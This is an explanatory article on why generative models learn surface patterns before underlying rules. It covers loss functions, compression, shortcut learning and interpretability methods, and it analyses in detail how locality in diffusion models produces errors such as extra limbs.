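# Why generative models reproduce patterns without knowing which features matter, and what interpretability can show

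## What a generative model is trained to do, and what that leaves out

A generative model is a computer program that produces new data resembling a collection of examples, which may be text, images, the paths of planets or the shapes of molecules. Most generative models today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic governed by millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers start with random weights, run the network on examples, measure how badly it reproduces them, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the output can be hard to tell from real examples.

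Users often need an output that works rather than one that resembles the training data. A chemist wants a molecule that binds and an engineer wants a bracket that holds its load, but either design can look right and fail in use. A surface pattern is a regularity in how data look, which a model can copy without modeling the process that produced it. An underlying rule is the law, mechanism or constraint that produced the data, or that determines whether an output works. Both leave traces in the training examples, but the examples do not label which traces come from the rule. A model that starts by copying surface patterns may still end up containing the rule, but this varies from case to case and has to be tested empirically.

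### Prediction and its score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words (a digit is often a token of its own). Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training then looks up the token that really came next. If the model gave that token probability $p$, the penalty is $-\log p$, which is zero for a model that was certain and right, and grows as $p$ shrinks. The penalties for a text of $n$ tokens add up to the loss:

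$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of one half for the right token gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Only the right token's probability is included in the sum. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that the wrong tokens lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to one. To write new text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

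Many image generators learn by denoising instead. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that the method could produce high-quality pictures. During training, random noise is mixed into a picture at one of 1,000 levels, from barely visible to pure static, and the network estimates that noise. The loss is the squared difference between the estimated noise and the actual noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from static and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of 1,000 steps. The two kinds of training are more similar than they seem, because the full mathematical form of this loss is an upper bound on $-\log p$ for the whole picture.

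### What the loss counts

Learning a feature of the data reduces a generative model's training loss by the drop in $-\log p$, summed over the places where the feature helps. This sum is not weighted by how much a user cares about the feature.

Suppose a model predicts a technical report of 1,000 tokens, and getting the style right (the vocabulary, the sentence forms, the order of the parts) makes each correct token about 2.7 times as probable. This lowers the loss by 1 nat per token, or 1,000 nats in all. Suppose also that one digit in the report, in a load limit, decides whether a structure stands. Guessing evenly among ten digits adds $\ln 10$, about 2.3 nats, to the loss, while predicting the correct digit with certainty adds nothing. Getting the style right therefore lowers the loss more than 400 times as much as getting the digit right, even though the digit is nearly the whole value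 of the report to an engineer.

This loss, called cross-entropy, also ignores how close a wrong answer is to the right one. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) describes this as useful for words, since neighbouring entries in a vocabulary can have unrelated meanings. It is a drawback for numbers, because when the answer is 8, probability assigned to 7 is penalised as much as probability assigned to 2. *DEL* (2026), a paper on teaching language models numbers, describes one fix, in which people who have decided that distance matters add a penalty that grows with the distance between the predicted digits and the correct one.

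Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved something close to the one-digit example in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. Their task is to copy a string of zeros and ones, and their theorem covers a wide class of transformers, the network design behind most language models. If such a model confidently copies one sequence at every length, then at large enough lengths there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same average loss per token. They tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model, by comparing a run of zeros with the same run ending in a one. The results were noisy, but as the strings grew longer, the average losses tended to converge while the probability of copying the string ending in a one correctly collapsed. Much of the effect comes from averaging, because the penalty for the wrong bit is divided by the length of the string.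 Training often uses the same average, though, and in the limiting case where the first string is copied perfectly, the training signal that would correct the error also vanishes.

For images, a model's loss can be a very poor guide to the quality of the pictures it generates. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a program that draws from an excellent model 1% of the time and outputs white noise the other 99%. The program gives any real picture at least one hundredth of the probability that the excellent model gives it, so its loss is higher by at most $\ln 100$, about 4.61 nats. Even on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the losses of competing models can differ by thousands of nats, so the program could have a lower loss than a respectable model. Conversely, a lookup table of training pictures produces flawless images but has a very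 high loss on new ones.

Ho and colleagues encountered a milder, practical version of this problem. In their best image model, more than half of the bits needed to encode a picture exactly encoded detail that no viewer could see (1.97 bits per colour value, against 1.78 for everything else). They changed the weighting of the loss so that nearly clean pictures counted for less. This made the score under the original loss slightly worse, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits, but improved the standard measure of image quality, on which lower is better, from 13.51 to 3.17. *Rho-1* (2024) took a comparable approach to text, using a second model to select the tokens worth training on, and reported an average gain of 6.8% across 15 tasks. In both cases, people added a judgement of importance that was missing from the plain loss.

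### The argument that good prediction leads to the rule

A feature with a small relative weight in the loss still contributes to it. Training data may contain millions of such reports, and once a model has learned their style, the remaining loss comes from details like the digit. If the digit follows from other numbers in the report by a formula, a model can eliminate its 2.3 nats of loss on reports it has never seen only by doing something equivalent to the formula. On this view, the order in which a model learns things depends on their weight in the loss, but with enough data and training it learns the rule too.

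Information theory makes the argument much stronger. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that any predictor can serve as a file compressor. Arithmetic coding turns the probability $p$ that a model assigns to the data into a code of almost exactly $-\log_2 p$ bits, so lowering the loss is the same as shrinking the compressed file. The best way to shrink data that follow a rule is usually to store the rule. For example, a program that multiplies takes up far less space than a table of a million products.

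There is an ideal version of this, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. Solomonoff's predictor averages over every predictor $q$ that a computer could run, giving each a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of its program in bits. For any data $x$, its loss satisfies

$$-\log_2 S(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q)$$

The ideal predictor's total loss exceeds any other predictor's by at most the length of that predictor's program, however much data there is. If the true rule fits in 1,000 bits, the ideal predictor loses at most 1,000 bits in total from not knowing the rule at the start, so it cannot keep missing a regularity that a short program can describe.

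Real models show some of this generality. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained mainly on text, to compress small patches of photographs and recordings of speech. It shrank the photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It shrank the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a format designed for sound. These figures exclude the size of the model itself, which is enormous.

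The same reasoning explains why a model might learn an abstract feature such as truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) calculates the loss in a toy language where some statements are true, with an answer fixed by the subject, and the rest have a random answer. When there are many possible answers and half of the statements are true, distinguishing the two kinds lowers the loss by about 0.69 nats per answer, so the loss favours a truth feature even though no one specifies it as a goal.

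### Shortcuts and underspecification

The compression argument is sound for Solomonoff's predictor, which no computer can run. Ordinary training adjusts the weights of one fixed network in small steps, and its loss does not penalize the length of the program that the weights amount to. By Delétang and colleagues' count, Llama 2 7B, a Meta language model, compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but to about 1,409% when the weights are included. A network that large can store a great many special cases. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), the known links between prediction and compression do not yet yield guarantees for concrete large language models.

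A network can learn a shortcut, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network passed a test on new pictures of the same kind, but it did no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned the positions. Only an out-of-distribution test like this one, on conditions that the training data did not cover, could have exposed the problem. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a real network that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken the picture, for instance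 from a metal token on the scan.

When the data allow several solutions, the one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some solutions over others. A convolutional network, which treats all parts of an image alike, could not have used the positions.

These examples are classifiers, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a classifier can rely solely on any feature that separates the categories. A generative model has to reproduce the star's shape as well as its position, which rules out the simplest shortcuts but not all of them. Each next-token prediction is itself a choice among alternatives, so a model can lower its loss by using any cue that correlates with the right token in the training data.

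Even when training data contain no misleading cue, they may not determine a single solution. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data, which are examples set aside from the same source. They repeatedly trained networks for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only details such as the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. Held-out scores stayed level, but the networks behaved differently on tests outside the training conditions. A misleading dataset can't fully explain this, because identically trained networks should then share the same defect. The held-out score gave engineers no basis for choosing among the networks, so which one they got depended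 on chance.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw practically the same skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other had the same layout but was trained in the ordinary way to reproduce the finished picture. In the bred network, the skull's symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two halves are built from unrelated patches, the symmetry appears only in the last layer, and changing a weight smears the picture. The comparison shows that a perfect output doesn't imply an orderly internal structure, but these are toy networks that draw one image each, so it doesn't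 show how common such patchwork is in large models.

### Looking inside

The trained skull network is easy to inspect because each of its internal numbers can be drawn as an image. Large models offer nothing like that. While it processes an input, a network computes thousands of intermediate numbers per layer, its activations, and a feature is a property of the input that this activity represents. No engineer chose the features or attached labels to them. Training kept whatever lowered the loss, and a single feature usually occupies many numbers at once, while a single number often takes part in several features (superposition is the leading explanation). Researchers mostly rely on these tools:

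- A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. If it works on fresh inputs, the quantity is there to be read.
- An intervention changes an activation on purpose while the network runs. Researchers then check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers name each dictionary entry by looking at the inputs that activate it.
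- A circuit is a set of connected internal components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers find one by disabling or swapping components and keeping those that the behaviour depends on.

None of them is foolproof, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists cases where such methods "explained" networks with random weights.

Interpretability tools support three different findings, which are often confused. A feature is encoded if someone can read it from the activations. It is used if changing it changes the output as expected. It is transferable if the model relies on it in new tasks. The cases ahead range from image generators to engineering design, and the disputes in them are usually about which of these findings the evidence supports.

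A network can encode information without using it. A probe is a separate model trained after the original network, and Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's success is a correlation, which doesn't show whether the original network uses the information. He cites an experiment in which probes could recover a linguistic property even though it had the same value in every training example and was therefore useless for the task.

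In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by erasing information from BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words. A probe could read from BERT's last layer whether a word began a phrase, with 85% accuracy against 59% for always giving the more common answer. After they erased that information, BERT still identified visible words with 94% accuracy. When the words were hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 56.9%. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech cut accuracy on visible words from 94% to 12%. Part of that drop came from general damage to the activations, since removing the same number of random directions cut accuracy to 56%. A later comparison, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), confirmed that the original erasing method was imprecise and that newer ones isolate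 the target better. This imprecision is less of a concern for the phrase-boundary result, because that erasure barely changed accuracy. But the result covers only the last layer, and BERT may well use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

An intervention shows that a feature matters in the task where researchers intervened, but the network may use other mechanisms for other tasks. Kumar and colleagues give a small example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but when the items were three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten in all three trials. Newer models get sums like these right, and three trials are weak evidence, but the example illustrates how a model might use different methods to add different kinds of things.

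Testing for transfer requires a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) start from a postulated world model, meaning a domain's possible states and the rules by which they change. They fine-tune the network (train it further) on many small made-up datasets whose answers depend only on the state. A network that has absorbed the world model should extend those answers to new inputs by treating inputs that share a state alike and telling different states apart. A model can predict accurately in its original task and still fail this test, as their planetary orbit predictor did. Models that did better on the test also did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depended on the same world model.

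## Image generators that draw the wrong number of limbs

An image generator can draw convincing skin, fabric and shadows and still give a hand six fingers. A model can learn skin texture from small pieces of photographs, but getting the number of fingers right depends on the whole hand. For some small image generators, researchers now have equations that predict most of what a trained network will draw in each picture, including extra limbs.

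### Denoising and the score

The networks in question are diffusion models, the generators that learn by denoising, which also produce video and designs for mechanical parts. Write $x_0$ for a training picture, treated as a long list of pixel values, and $\eta$ for an equally long list of random numbers. The noisy picture at time $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\eta$$

The number $a_t$ falls from 1, where $x_t$ is the original picture, to 0, where it is only noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and estimates the noise $\eta$. Many combinations of picture and noise could have produced the same $x_t$, so the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of $\eta$ over those combinations, weighted by their probability given $x_t$.

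This average also gives a direction in which to move the pixels. Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability density of noisy pictures at time $t$. Its score, $s_t(x) = \nabla \log p_t(x)$, is the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the log-probability fastest. Tweedie's theorem, a standard result in statistics, connects the score to the average noise:

$$s_t(x) = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\;\mathbb{E}[\eta \mid x_t = x]$$

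A network that estimates the noise therefore estimates the score too, up to a known factor. Each step of generation moves every pixel slightly in the direction of the score, undoes a little of the dimming caused by $\sqrt{a_t}$, and lowers $t$, until $t$ reaches 0. One common version adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise determines the final picture. Researchers can then test a theory on individual pictures.

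### Why a perfect model would only copy

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from a puzzle about this procedure. Any real training set is finite. If it contains $N$ pictures $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$, the noisy pictures form $N$ overlapping clouds, one around each dimmed original, and the score has an exact formula:

$$s_t(x) = \frac{1}{1-a_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i(x)\,\bigl(\sqrt{a_t}\,x^{(i)} - x\bigr), \qquad W_i(x) = \frac{e^{-\|x-\sqrt{a_t}\,x^{(i)}\|^2/2(1-a_t)}}{\sum_j e^{-\|x-\sqrt{a_t}\,x^{(j)}\|^2/2(1-a_t)}}$$

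Each term in the sum pulls the current picture towards one training picture. The weight $W_i$ is the probability that the current picture is a noisy version of training picture $i$, and the weights add up to 1.

The weights are nearly even when there is a lot of noise and become extremely uneven as the noise disappears. Suppose the squared distance from the current picture to one dimmed training picture is 1.0, and the squared distance to another is 1.2. When the noise variance, $1-a_t$, is 0.9, the nearer picture gets about 1.1 times the weight of the other. When the variance has fallen to 0.01, it gets about 22,000 times as much. Moving closer to a training picture also raises its weight, which strengthens the pull towards it, and the process ends exactly on one training picture.

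A diffusion model that minimized its training loss perfectly would only reproduce its training pictures. Giulio Biroli, a physicist at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, says in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity*, "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize." Collecting more pictures doesn't realistically solve this, since Kamb and Ganguli note that the number needed to cover the space of possible pictures grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real diffusion models do sometimes reproduce training pictures, but most of their output is new. Any originality must come from failing to reach the minimum of their training loss in a way that still produces sensible pictures.

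### Mosaics of patches

Kamb and Ganguli looked for the cause in convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of a picture. This design has two consequences:

- Locality: the network's estimate for a pixel depends only on a window of pixels around it.
- Translational equivariance: shifting the input picture shifts the output by the same amount, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears.

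Kamb and Ganguli then worked out the best possible score estimate under each restriction. With equivariance alone, the procedure can only produce shifted copies of training pictures. Locality has a much larger effect, because the program computes a separate set of weights for every pixel by comparing the window around that pixel with the window at the same place in each training picture. Pixels that are far apart can therefore end up following different training pictures. They call this procedure the local score machine.

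Imposing both restrictions gives the equivariant local score machine, in which a patch may also come from anywhere in a training picture. For a pixel $p$ with value $x_p$ and surrounding window $x_{\Omega(p)}$, the estimate is

$$s_t(x)_p \approx \frac{1}{1-a_t}\sum_{q} W_q\,\bigl(\sqrt{a_t}\,q_0 - x_p\bigr), \qquad W_q \propto e^{-\|x_{\Omega(p)}-\sqrt{a_t}\,q\|^2/2(1-a_t)}$$

The sum runs over every patch $q$ in every training picture, and $q_0$ is the pixel at the patch's centre. This is the ideal score formula with patches in place of whole pictures. The same feedback loop now operates separately in each neighbourhood, so the result is a mosaic of training patches. Both machines are equations that a computer can apply directly to the training pictures, without any training.

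According to a theorem in the paper, if the process converges, every pixel in the finished mosaic has exactly the value of the central pixel of some training patch, and that patch is the closest match to the pixel's surroundings. The simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. The ideal score can return only those two. With windows of 3 by 3 pixels and edges that wrap around, the local machines can return any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the window around it. Stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule, as do a huge number of other patterns, but a lone black pixel on a white background does not. Every small region of such a picture is consistent, but the whole picture resembles neither training example.

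Two adjustments bring the theory closer to real networks. Most convolutional networks surround the picture with a border of zeros, which reveals how close a pixel is to the edge, so the adjusted equations match corner patches only with corner patches and edge patches only with edge patches. The window also has to shrink during generation. Kamb and Ganguli measured trained networks and found that the window was large at the start, when the picture was mostly noise, and small at the end. Their conference talk explains why this helps. Complete pictures are so far apart that the weights settle on a single one while there is still a lot of noise. Small patches have fewer pixels and lie closer together, so shrinking the window keeps the weight spread over many candidates. The window size at each step is the theory's only adjustable quantity, and Kamb and Ganguli fitted it to the trained networks.

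### How well the theory predicts individual pictures

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, a ResNet and a U-Net, on small pictures: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (FashionMNIST), photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) and faces (CelebA). They gave each network and the equations the same starting noise and compared the two results pixel by pixel. The measure is $r^2$, the share of the variation in pixel values that the prediction accounts for, with 1 being a perfect match. These are the median values from their conference poster:

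| Training pictures | Network | Patches from anywhere | Patches from the same place | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| CelebA | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| MNIST | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
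| CelebA | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR10 | U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The best figure for each dataset matches the one in the abstract of the final conference paper, although one passage in that paper gives 0.90 for the ResNets trained on CIFAR10 and FashionMNIST. Part of each figure is easy to achieve. On FashionMNIST, where many pictures look alike, even the ideal score reaches 0.80 against the U-Net. The CIFAR10 result is much more impressive because the pictures vary widely and the ideal score reaches only about 0.4.

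Faces are an exception, but they are consistent with the theory. The U-Net trained on CelebA behaves more like the machine that takes patches from the same place. Its window can cover the whole picture, so it can detect each pixel's position, which helps when eyes and mouths always appear in the same places. The ResNet's window covers at most 17 by 17 pixels of a 32 by 32 picture, and its faces are less orderly.

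The equations predict a network's pictures considerably less well when the network uses attention. An attention layer lets the computation for one location draw directly on any other, which breaks the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli compared their unmodified equations with 100 pictures from a public U-Net with attention and found a median $r^2$ of 0.77. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to form a recognizable object from the mosaic that the equations predicted, often by separating a foreground object and smoothing the background. Other pictures were incoherent and closely resembled the prediction, or were coherent and resembled it very little. The theory therefore describes part of what such a network does, but not how it makes objects coherent.

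*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar patch-based method, developed independently, whose outputs look like those of trained networks. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to models whose pixels take only a few values. With eight values per pixel and 5,000 CIFAR10 training pictures, the network's first choice for a pixel agreed with the paper's formula 92% of the time for 3 by 3 windows, but only 82% of the time for 7 by 7 windows. There are about 134 million possible 3 by 3 patches and about $10^{44}$ possible 7 by 7 patches, so the training set contains a negligible fraction of the larger ones. The formula then has few close matches, while a trained network can interpolate. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the exact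 equations to large generators, which use wide windows as well as attention.

### Why limbs go wrong

Kamb suspected a local mechanism before he developed the theory. He told Quanta Magazine that the extra fingers in early AI-generated images reminded him of embryos, whose cells organize themselves using signals from their neighbours and occasionally produce an extra finger.

The networks trained on FashionMNIST made similar mistakes, drawing trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. Given the same starting noise, the equations often produced the same mistake in the same picture, and the cause is easy to find because every step of the equations can be inspected. Late in generation, the windows of all the networks were less than about five pixels wide. The pictures are 28 pixels wide, so a window on one trouser leg doesn't reach the other. The calculation for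 a pixel at the edge of a possible leg therefore can't take account of how many legs there already are. If the patch looks like the start of a leg, the calculation pushes it towards the nearest training patch showing a leg. Influence can spread from one neighbourhood to the next over several steps, but distant parts of the picture can't affect each other within a step.

The earlier steps use larger windows and settle the rough layout, which is why most clothes come out with the right number of parts. Errors arise when the rough layout leaves a region ambiguous and the later steps resolve it locally. Each leg can then match the training data well even though the pair of trousers is impossible. The same process that combines a familiar sleeve with a familiar collar in a new way can also add a third sleeve. In these small networks, the late steps don't encode the count, because the information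 needed to compute it lies outside the window.

Attention should help, and Kamb and Ganguli report that networks with attention are more consistent across the picture. But their U-Net with attention still drew a recognizable dog with three eyes, and the positions of the eyes lined up with features in the mosaic that the equations produced from the same noise. They also show a comparable defect from a much larger model. These individual examples suggest that locality contributes to errors in large models, but they don't measure how much.

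### Where the locality comes from

Kamb and Ganguli treat locality as an inductive bias that comes from the architecture of convolutional networks. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*. They point out that Kamb and Ganguli have to take the window size from a trained network because their theory doesn't predict it. They add that a U-Net's window generally covers the whole picture, and that transformers also generate new pictures, though they have no built-in preference for nearby pixels.

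Their alternative starts with the best denoiser that uses only linear arithmetic, known as the Wiener filter. Any set of pictures has principal components, which are patterns of pixels that tend to vary together, such as an overall change in brightness. The filter splits a noisy picture into these patterns and keeps a fraction of each one:

$$\text{fraction kept} = \frac{\lambda_i^2}{\lambda_i^2 + \sigma^2}$$

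Here $\lambda_i^2$ is the variance of pattern $i$ across the training pictures and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. With a noise variance of 1, the filter keeps 90% of a pattern with variance 9 but about 9% of a pattern with variance 0.1, because most of the signal in the second pattern is noise. In varied photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones are not, so the filter estimates each pixel mainly from its neighbours, even though no one restricted it to nearby pixels.

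Lukoianov and colleagues measured how much each output pixel of a trained network changes when an input pixel changes. On CIFAR10, the sensitive region was a compact area around the pixel, as the Wiener filter predicts. On centred portraits, the region wasn't local, and the estimate for one eye depended partly on the other eye. They also created new correlations between distant pixels by editing the training pictures too slightly for a viewer to notice. Networks trained on the edited pictures became sensitive in the corresponding places, which would not have happened if locality came solely from the architecture. The Wiener filter also matched trained networks better than the earlier analytic models, including Kamb and Ganguli's. Using windows derived from the data in Kamb and Ganguli's equations gave the best match.

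Some of Kamb and Ganguli's own measurements also suggest that the architecture sets a maximum window size, and that something learned from the data determines how much of it the network uses. Late in generation, their ResNet could have used a window of 17 pixels but used fewer than five, and their U-Net could have used the entire picture but used only part of it.

The architecture still matters. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces and started them from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the picture three times before enlarging it, drew fairly realistic new faces. A version that shrinks it four times, and so has a larger window, mostly copied training pictures. A version that shrinks it twice drew badly distorted faces. Two other versions kept the standard window size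 but had fewer internal channels or treated the border differently, and their pictures were blurred or had features in the wrong places. The data were identical, so their statistics can't explain these differences, and window size can't explain the results of the last two versions.

Levine and Weiss also show the limits of the linear account. A diffusion model with a linear denoiser can learn only the average picture and the correlations between pairs of pixels, so it would produce identical output for any two datasets that share them. Sharp, realistic faces require more information. They conclude that a diffusion model works only when the bias of its architecture suits the data. This position seems the most plausible, although 1,000 pictures is a very small training set, and a larger one might have stopped the four-step version from copying. In their revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues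 are closer to this position than their title suggests. They accept that architecture influences the quality of the pictures, and say its main role is to capture locality that is already in the data.

How to fix limb errors depends on whether locality comes from the architecture or the training data. If it came only from the architecture, a wider window would let a network count legs. But if the training data favour nearby pixels, a network with access to the whole picture may still rely mainly on them, because they provide most of the reduction in loss. Work on transformers supports this second possibility. An, Wang and colleagues found in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* that these networks lack the bias earlier research had identified in U-Nets. They identified a different one, the locality of the attention maps, which are the weights that determine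 how much each location draws on the others.

### When locality gives the right count

Locality can also help a model draw the correct number of objects. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained diffusion models on computer-made scenes containing one to three simple objects, then asked them to draw more than three. Along with the noise, each model received a grid marking where objects should go. One model, whose grid marked every object, could draw up to seven in the right places. Another had the same architecture and training pictures, but its grid marked only one randomly chosen object during training, and it could draw only two in the right places.

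Bradley then found that in the successful model, the score at each pixel depended on nearby pixels and nearby location marks. In the unsuccessful one, it also depended on distant marks. To test whether this caused the failure, Bradley rebuilt the unsuccessful model so that only nearby pixels and marks could affect each pixel's score, and retrained it on the same data. The rebuilt model could draw nine objects.

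A local rule works here because someone outside the network has already done the counting. The network can get the total right without computing it, by putting one object at each marked location. A request for a picture of a hand doesn't include the location of each finger, so the network has to arrange the fingers itself. Bradley also examined SDXL, a large text-to-image model. Its scores depended mainly on nearby pixels, but the prompt's effect mostly wasn't limited to particular regions. There was evidence of a comparable separation among its learned internal features, with different features responding to different parts of the prompt. Large models may therefore combine concepts much as in the grid, but using separate features instead of separate places.

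### Why local detail comes first

Even a network that takes in the whole picture has to learn large-scale rules from examples, and it needs more examples to learn them than to learn local rules. *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many more for an artificial language called the random hierarchy model.

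Every sentence in this language starts from a single symbol at the top of a tree. The symbol expands into $s$ symbols at the level below, each of those expands into $s$ more, and after $L$ levels the sentence has $s^L$ visible tokens. Each symbol has $m$ possible expansions, chosen at random when the language is created and then fixed. The expansions of one symbol are synonyms, because swapping one for another never breaks a rule higher up. No expansion belongs to two symbols. The rules at level 1 determine which small groups of neighbouring tokens are allowed, and the rules at level $L$ apply to the sentence as a whole.

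A network trained only on finished sentences can infer the hidden symbols from context. Synonyms occur with the same neighbours at the same frequencies, so the network can learn to treat them alike, much as earlier language software learned to relate words that appear in similar sentences. Once it has grouped the synonyms at one level, it can treat each group as a single symbol and learn patterns one level up.

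The difficulty is that the statistical signal weakens with each level. If there are $v$ symbols in each level's vocabulary, Favero and colleagues calculate that, from level 2 up, the relevant correlations have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{v^3 m^{\ell+2}}$. With $P$ training sentences, random fluctuations have a size of about $1/\sqrt{v^2 m P}$. The signal becomes detectable when the two are equal, which gives

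$$P \approx v\,m^{\ell+1}$$

For a fixed vocabulary, learning the rules at level $\ell$ therefore takes a number of sentences proportional to $m^{\ell+1}$.

In a language with $m = 10$, $s = 2$ and $L = 4$, each sentence has 16 tokens. Up to a constant factor, learning the rules for pairs of tokens takes about 100 sentences. Each doubling of the span requires ten times as much data, so the rules for blocks of four take 1,000 sentences, those for blocks of eight take 10,000, and the rule that joins the two halves of the sentence takes 100,000.

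If the vocabulary has 20 symbols per level, half of all possible pairs are allowed at each point in the tree. A model that has learned only the first two levels will get all twelve of the lower-level expansions right. If it combines the resulting blocks at random, each of the three remaining expansions has a one-in-two chance of being allowed, so only one sentence in eight will be entirely correct. Every block of four tokens will still be correct, even in the incorrect sentences. A picture of a hand with well-drawn fingers but too many of them is a natural analogue, though no one knows the "grammar" of hands.

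The model needs a lot of training data, but only a minute fraction of this language's roughly $2 \times 10^{16}$ correct sentences, because it can reuse each rule wherever it applies. Reusing rules also meant the networks in this experiment could produce correct sentences that weren't in their training data. They were large enough to memorize the training set, as the ideal score does, so Favero and colleagues stopped training when the loss on held-out sentences stopped improving.

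In tests, a convolutional U-Net learned the levels in order, and the number of sentences it needed followed the formula. A simple algorithm that groups synonyms by their correlations needed data in the same proportion. Favero and colleagues also swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much the network's activations changed. As the training set grew, the deeper layers became insensitive to swaps at higher and higher levels. The network began to follow the rules at each level just when it became insensitive to synonym swaps at the level below. This is good evidence that it encoded the hidden symbols. The close match in timing makes it likely that the network also used them, but showing this directly would require intervening on the activations.

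Real text and images have no known rules to check against, so Favero and colleagues tested the broader prediction that coherence spreads from short distances to long ones during training. They trained a language diffusion model with about 165 million weights on web text. After $10^8$ tokens, it produced a jumble of words. After $10^9$, it wrote plausible short phrases in sentences that made no sense, and after $10^{10}$, its text stayed coherent over longer passages. Two measurements supported this impression. As training went on, correlations between words extended over greater distances, and a separate language model, Llama 2 7B, could use longer stretches of the generated text to predict the next word.

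For images, the researchers trained a U-Net with attention on ImageNet, a collection of varied photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels. It first produced textures, then vague areas of colour, then recognizable parts of objects that didn't fit together, and finally coherent scenes. To measure this progression, the researchers passed generated and real pictures through an image classifier whose early layers respond to local detail and whose later layers respond to larger structures. The generated pictures came to match real ones in the early layers before the later ones. Since the U-Net had attention, a narrow window can't be the whole reason that global consistency came last. The test confirms the order, but it doesn't show whether global consistency came last because it takes more examples to learn or because of something else, such as the greater weight of local detail in the loss.

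### Limb errors in current generators

Anatomical errors still recur in 2026. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), human evaluators found that even the strongest image generators still made mistakes such as distorted human figures. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) tests whether vision models notice flaws in generated pictures, and hand or limb errors were the most common flaws in the flawed Midjourney images selected for it. In October, *Diagnose-to-Generate* (2026) described a collection of structural errors in images from four generators, including Google's Nano Banana Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-Image. Human anatomy and animal anatomy were two of the collection's four main categories.

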